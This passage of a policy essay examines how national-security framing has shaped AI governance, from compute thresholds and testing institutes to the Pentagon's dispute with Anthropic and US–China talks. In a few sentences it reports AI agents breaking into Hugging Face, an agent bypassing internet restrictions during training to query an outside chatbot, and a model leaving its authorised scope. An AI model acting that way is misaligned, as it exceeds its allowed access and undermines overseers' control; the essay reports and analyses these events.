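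The politics of that month are a better explanation. Donald Trump had returned to office less than four weeks before Kyle's speech. Three days before the speech, at a summit in Paris, US vice-president JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Some American conservatives saw AI safety as a cover for censorship, so a promise to stay away from bias and speech would have reassured them, though no published document shows that Kyle had this audience in mind. He also had a domestic reason to sound optimistic, since he wanted AI to drive growth and was announcing an agreement with Anthropic the same day.

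The tests on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control were already planned or under way when the security label was introduced. Work on bias was cut, probably for political reasons, and the label was used to justify the cut.

Less than four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name without adding "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but most of the tasks he gave the centre concerned national security. It was to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI, and track the international competition. It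 was also to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

Carvao (2025) noticed the contradiction in Lutnick's promise to enforce security standards without letting them limit innovators. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was less concerned and welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission". The parent agency and the voluntary testing agreements with developers did survive. Lutnick's list does not mention loss of control, but he introduced it with "such as", so loss of control could still be covered.

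The change of president explains the American renaming better than security framing does, because Lutnick presented the new name as a break with people who had misused that framing. Both governments kept testing for weapons and cyber attacks, one under the name "security" and the other under "innovation". But framing can still influence what such a body finds by influencing what it tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek's model because Lutnick had told it to examine adversaries' systems. The test may be sound, and Anthropic later cited it in arguing for a lead over China.

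### Computing power as a legal trigger

Testing institutes can advise, but they can't make a developer do anything. For that, lawmakers needed a way to say which models a rule covers before anyone knows what the models can do. They chose the amount of computation used in training, which they count in operations, roughly single additions or multiplications. A common estimate for language models is:

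training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵.

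| Rule | Threshold | Legal basis | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Defense Production Act | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | EU single-market law | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents |
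| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Ordinary state law | Publish information about the model and report critical incidents; companies with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework |

The invented model is above the European threshold but has only 12% of the computation that would bring it under SB 53.

All three are based on the idea that more computation makes models more capable in general, and that more capable models can do more harm. Researchers have strong evidence for the first claim, because language models' predictions improved quite regularly as developers scaled up training. The second claim is less certain, because a model can become much better at translation or law without helping anyone make a weapon.

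In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Smaller models often outperform larger, older ones because developers find better data and training methods. Researchers working with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ to catch models with that ability would then miss those trained with less computation. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

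DeepSeek shows the problem. Its V3 model, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is only a third of the computation needed to reach even the European threshold. Yet the reasoning model built on V3 alarmed Washington in January 2025, and within two months OpenAI had called for a possible ban on Chinese models.

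In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds. They argue that developers can estimate computation before training starts, that outsiders can check it fairly easily, and that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. They recommend using a threshold as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, but not as the only basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. The EU AI Act uses its threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a similar way. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not.

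California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. SB 53 imposed much lighter duties, which probably mattered more to him than the science of scaling.

The three rules have similar thresholds but different justifications. Biden's order defined the models it covered by their potential risk to national security, the economy or public health. The European law also covers public health and fundamental rights, and it excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes. Lawmakers therefore did not need a security framing to adopt such a threshold. By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had brought general-purpose AI to wide attention, and lawmakers needed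 a measurable criterion for regulating it.

In the United States, framing AI as a security threat let Biden require reports from developers without asking Congress for a new law. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. This was a mild exceptional measure, and the framing made it possible. It was also easy to reverse, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The EU and California thresholds took longer to pass but remained in force after the federal one ended.

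### After the break-ins

The break-ins of July 2026 gave companies and governments a reason to act. OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

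In September, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed a restriction on internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

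Events explain these pauses better than the security framing does. OpenAI had described AI as a security matter for years without stopping its training runs, and stopped them only after its own agents had attacked another company. Its cyber thresholds may have made pausing easier, since staff already had a category for dangerous cyber abilities and stricter controls to apply. But lawsuits, customers and a possible share sale would have pushed it towards caution however it described the risk. The companies also chose how long each pause lasted.

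The US government began responding before the break-ins. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the models' cyber abilities. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, so it cannot have caused the order. Growing capabilities are the more likely cause, since Claude Mythos Preview had already broken into a simulated company network in the spring.

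After the incidents, Trump refused to go much further. He said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that he had promised never to stifle the technology. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of control:

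- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended access to technical systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the results.

The accord's list of dangers comes from the security framing, but its remedy is ordinary corporate auditing, of the kind banks undergo. The accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and sets no detailed standards for the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

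The accord has since become somewhat more concrete. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. At the meeting, officials also repeated their view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

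On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the White House said the new term captures the technology's "promise" and "potential". The order's apparently limited effect suggests that changing official vocabulary does not reliably change policy. Five days after the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, but its first task was to write a report within 120 days.

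The binding American rules came from state legislatures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. That December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Supporters talked about biological weapons and cyber attacks, so a security framing of sorts preceded both laws and helped decide which harms they cover. Both bills still went through committees, lobbying and amendments rather than an emergency procedure. The break-ins of 2026 came too late to influence either legislature's vote.

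In the United States, both supporters and opponents of binding AI rules cited security threats. Supporters pointed to the danger of the models themselves, while opponents resisted anything that might slow American companies because they feared losing to China. The opponents mostly prevailed at the federal level.

### A security power used against a developer

Earlier in 2026, the same administration had used an exceptional power against an AI company, but not because its models were too dangerous. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then insisted that September on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

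Neither side gave way, and in February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk in notices sent under two laws. A supply-chain risk here is the danger that somebody will tamper with a product the military depends on. The label stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law.

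In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and struck down one designation on 27 August. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Her strongest evidence was that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would be unlikely to do if it truly feared sabotage.

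A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that the law at issue did not require a bad motive and depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would alter the model to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary.

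This is the strongest argument for the designation, and it has some merit. A commander who relies on a model in wartime needs to know that it will still follow instructions after an update, whether the supplier is malicious or principled. But a supplier that announces its two restrictions during contract talks is not acting like a saboteur, and the Pentagon could protect itself by buying another model. In CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law against "hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Anthropic is arguing its own case, but it is hard to see which contractors the majority's reasoning would exclude, since many software companies restrict how customers use their products.

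Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

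The order of events suggests that the Pentagon used the security claim to justify a decision it had reached for other reasons. The parties had argued over contract terms for months before anyone called Anthropic a risk, and no new event or discovery about Claude appears to have prompted the change. The claim also had its own effect, however. Lin said in March, according to DW, that the government was free to stop using Anthropic's products, which required no security finding. But it needed the designation to stop other companies from using Claude in defence work, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

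This case comes closest to securitization as the theory describes it. An official named a threat to the nation and used a special power without the usual hearing, and the courts then served as an audience that could accept or reject the claim. The designation doesn't cover the rest of the federal government, and it didn't end Anthropic's dealings with the president, since the company signed the accord at the White House four days after the appeals court upheld the designation.

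## Does a national security framing make AI risks easier or harder to reduce?

Officials have invoked national security to justify both testing AI models and acting against Anthropic after the company limited military use of its models, so the same framing can support or undermine caution. The most pessimistic view comes from a study of how states handled earlier threats to humanity.

### Why great powers fail to protect humanity

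Nathan Sears's dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilisation. He argued that two accounts of such a danger compete. In one, the danger threatens everyone, and states should restrain themselves together. In the other, the threat is a rival who might gain the upper hand. Because no world government can act for humanity, macrosecuritization (treating a danger as a security threat to all humanity) depends on the great powers agreeing that they share the danger, and it fails when they fear each other more.

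Sears studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72), and AI (from 2014). He attributed the results to the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups that make security claims, and leaders' beliefs about the threat.

Atomic energy fits the thesis best. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would accept the risk of going first, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

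The biological case is more mixed. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme after signing it.

These cases provide little basis for predictions about AI. Part of the thesis, that failures leave the danger in place, is also true by definition, because Sears counts a case as a failure if states don't respond well enough to reduce the danger. He needs evidence that the national framing caused the failure, since rivalry between states could have caused both. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb in 1946 no matter how American officials described theirs.

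The AI case also leaves out the testing institutes, the break-ins of 2026 and the recent summits between the United States and China, because Sears died in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

Some differences between AI and bombs or pathogens make AI risks harder to reduce, while others make them easier. AI earns money and private companies build it, so restraint means giving up more income, and governments would have to control more parties. But unlike a bomb, an AI system could have aims of its own. If it escaped control, it could harm its owner first, which gives even a selfish government a reason for care that it lacked with nuclear weapons in 1946.

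A security policy that puts humanity first could also be dangerous. In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) say he presents security as largely positive, and they ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. As an extreme example of where securitization could lead, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a government that runs mass surveillance to stop anyone from developing destructive technology.

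### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the national security framing in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expects AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very fast. He argues that whoever controls the resulting superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over states with nuclear weapons. He thinks AI companies guard their models so badly that China could steal one at the critical moment. He therefore expects and wants the US government to take charge of the final stage of development, with far stricter security, and to stay ahead of China.

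Part of his argument is that a longer lead would leave more time for safety. With a lead of one or two years, he writes, the United States could spend an extra six months making sure the system was safe, but not with a lead of one or two months. He adds that once China saw it was going to lose, the United States could offer to share the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

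Critics who follow Sears reply that Aschenbrenner has adopted the account that made earlier efforts fail. They argue that China would take a crash programme as a sign that a race was on, whether or not it had been racing. The United States might also never feel that its lead was large enough to give any of it up. The Manhattan Project continued after American officials learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" when the United States was ahead. And if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have a reason to attack before the United States finished building superintelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention a pre-emptive strike on data centres as the extreme case.

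The critics also complain, fairly, that he dismisses a pause in a few words even though it is the obvious alternative. But they haven't shown that China would hold back if the United States did. If China didn't, American restraint might let someone else take the lead.

Much of the dispute depends on how long it takes to make such a system safe, which nobody knows. If six months is enough, a lead of a year or two is very valuable, but if it takes decades, no realistic lead would be long enough and only an agreement with China could provide enough time.

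The US government has only partly followed the essay. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that in late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up AI development. Two years later, private companies still ran frontier development.

### Military AI and older safety standards

A race can also lower safety standards for the weapons themselves, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the AI Now Institute. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race and existential risk to hurry AI into military use, and in the process replace established safety engineering with looser tests.

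MIL-STD-882, one of the established standards, sets out how the US defence department makes its systems safe. Engineers first list the hazards, then rate each one by its severity, from negligible to catastrophic (which includes a single death), and by its probability over the system's life. They try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on training and written procedures only as a last resort. They must verify that the risk has fallen, and an official senior enough for the level of remaining risk must formally accept it. For software, the standard also considers how much control the program has, and a program that could kill without human intervention needs the most rigorous checks.

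Suppose a military wants to use a language model to translate intercepted phone calls and help choose targets. One hazard is that a mistranslation makes a civilian look like a fighter and leads to the civilian's death, which counts as catastrophic severity. If the chance of such a death over the system's life is between one in 1,000 and one in 100, the 2012 edition's example figures make this a high risk, which only a very senior official may accept. Having a human translator check every call before a strike would lower the probability, but the risk would be medium even if the probability fell below one in a million. Reminding analysts that the model makes mistakes is one of the weakest remedies.

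The standard uses a likelihood-and-impact grid of the kind Cox criticised, and its top severity category is as open-ended as the one in the UK's register. But it requires somebody to name the hazard and take responsibility for it. Other safety-critical industries go further and set maximum failure rates. Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels, which allow a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest level, and once in ten at the loosest.

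General tests of a model can't supply such a figure. Developers test what someone could do with a model, while evaluators using MIL-STD-882 assess how a particular system could fail in a particular job and whom the failure would hurt. A model can therefore be below every catastrophic-risk threshold and still be unfit to help choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West compare assessing a particular system to aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general.

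Their American evidence is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was meant to work out how to evaluate such models for defence. They say the group looked at capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and that it ended with the creation of an office for rapid experimentation that had disclosed little about how it would test systems. The US Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

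Citing press investigations, Khlaaf and Myers West say that the Israeli military used general-purpose models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models handle Arabic poorly, and used the results to help identify targets. Another program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, which misses children without phones and anyone whose battery is flat. Errors accumulate when one program feeds another. For example, if three programs were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 86% of the time.

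A proper hazard analysis should have caught problems like these. But the examples do not show that arms-race talk caused the shortcuts. Israel was at war and had its own reasons to hurry, and the Pentagon may have run tests it did not publish. The paper's history is also somewhat idealized. It credits democratic deliberation for America's nuclear safety standards, but until the mid-1970s a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

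The criticism of existential-risk talk is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic talks about catastrophe more than most companies, yet it let the Pentagon blacklist it rather than drop its limits on military use. The criticism of arms-race talk fits Anthropic better, because it has argued for a long American lead.

### National measures that protect other countries

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that national security and the safety of humanity can support each other when governments agree on what the threat is, but not when they see each other as the threat. A state can also act alone, using agencies it already has, long before it could negotiate a treaty. This makes the biological weapons case more encouraging, because states gave up their programmes for their own reasons and negotiated the convention afterwards. The United States ended its programme to keep such weapons from spreading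 to its adversaries, but this also made the rest of the world a little safer.

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. A government may require this screening to protect its own citizens, but preventing an outbreak also protects people in other countries.

Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the same kind of side benefit. The US government might demand better security to keep a model from China, but that security would also keep it from criminals and terrorists, who could run a stolen copy without the developer's filters.

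| National measure | How it could help other countries | What could limit or reverse the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Criminals and terrorists can't steal the model either | Secrecy may also keep out independent safety researchers |
| Screening DNA orders | Fewer engineered outbreaks anywhere | Buyers can turn to suppliers abroad that don't screen |
| Ending one's own biological weapons programme | Fewer weapons to use, steal or release by accident | A rival can cheat if nobody inspects |
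| Restricting a rival's chips | The leader gains time for safety work | The leader may not use it, and the rival may retaliate |
| A crash programme for superintelligence | The same, if the leader gets far enough ahead | Rivals hurry too, or attack |

The measures in the first three rows reduce a danger directly. The last two help only if the leading country later uses its advantage to improve safety, which critics of "Situational Awareness" doubt will happen.

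The two aims also overlap because no nation can survive the collapse of civilisation. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues, in the case of nuclear weapons, that a state that neglects humanity's survival undermines its own.

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) try to turn this overlap into policy in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that managing risk protects American leadership in AI, because a disaster could set the technology back as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. They don't think companies can manage these risks alone, since companies lack national security expertise and a commercial incentive to do so. But companies hold most of the knowledge, and the private sector owns almost 94% of the computing power in the United States.

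Egan and her colleagues propose making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. They want officials to draft a plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. They also recommend talking to adversaries about how to respond to AI incidents. Most of these measures would be just as useful if the aim were to protect humanity, and the national security framing gave them a better chance with an administration that disliked the word "safety".

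But in this argument safety is a means to leadership, so officials get little guidance from it when the two conflict. If another three months of testing would let a Chinese company release a comparable model first, someone who cares mainly about leadership could reasonably skip the tests.

### The US–China dialogue as a test

Within a year, the United States and China tried the idea of talking to adversaries about incidents. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

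The two governments used different names for the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

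Chinese and US negotiators had already discussed AI during trade consultations before the summit, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). AI risk therefore reached the leaders partly as one item in a wider negotiation, which is closer to ordinary politics than to securitization.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", while having "no illusions" about their differences.

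An attack like the one on Hugging Face could cause a misunderstanding between countries. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, the Chinese government might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation without requiring either country to give up any advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, and both kept building missiles. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own agents.

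The US and China remained rivals while they held talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, in his account, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control. If China shares Bessent's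 version, it would considerably extend the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily collapse too.

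By early December the dialogue had produced an agreed alert channel, a plan to compare tests and disputed wording about military decisions. None of this is extraordinary action to protect humanity, so Sears would probably not have been surprised. But the two governments reached some agreement during a fight over chips, which supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view that rivals can cooperate on a danger they share.

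### When the framing helps

A national security framing is more likely to reduce risk when officials name the technology, or the criminals who might misuse it, as the threat, because other governments face the same problem and benefit from the same safeguards. When officials name a rival country as the threat, measures that make one country feel safer tend to alarm the other. Most governments do both at once, so the specific measure is a better guide to its effect on risk than the speech announcing it.

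Two governments can run the same test on the same model and compare the results. A promise that humans will make military decisions is much harder to check, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a target or merely approved what a program suggested. A promise that can't be checked may be broken in secret, as when the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after agreeing to a ban.

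Within each country, whether a national security framing makes AI risks easier or harder to reduce depends on who decides when a system is safe enough. A military that applies MIL-STD-882, the US Defense Department's system safety standard, has to name an official who accepts the remaining risk. If the military instead relies on the supplier's general tests and a claim that China is catching up, the framing becomes a reason not to name that official.

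The hardest safeguards to adopt are those that would make a country lose ground to its rival. None of the AI measures that Trump and Xi have announced would clearly do that. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
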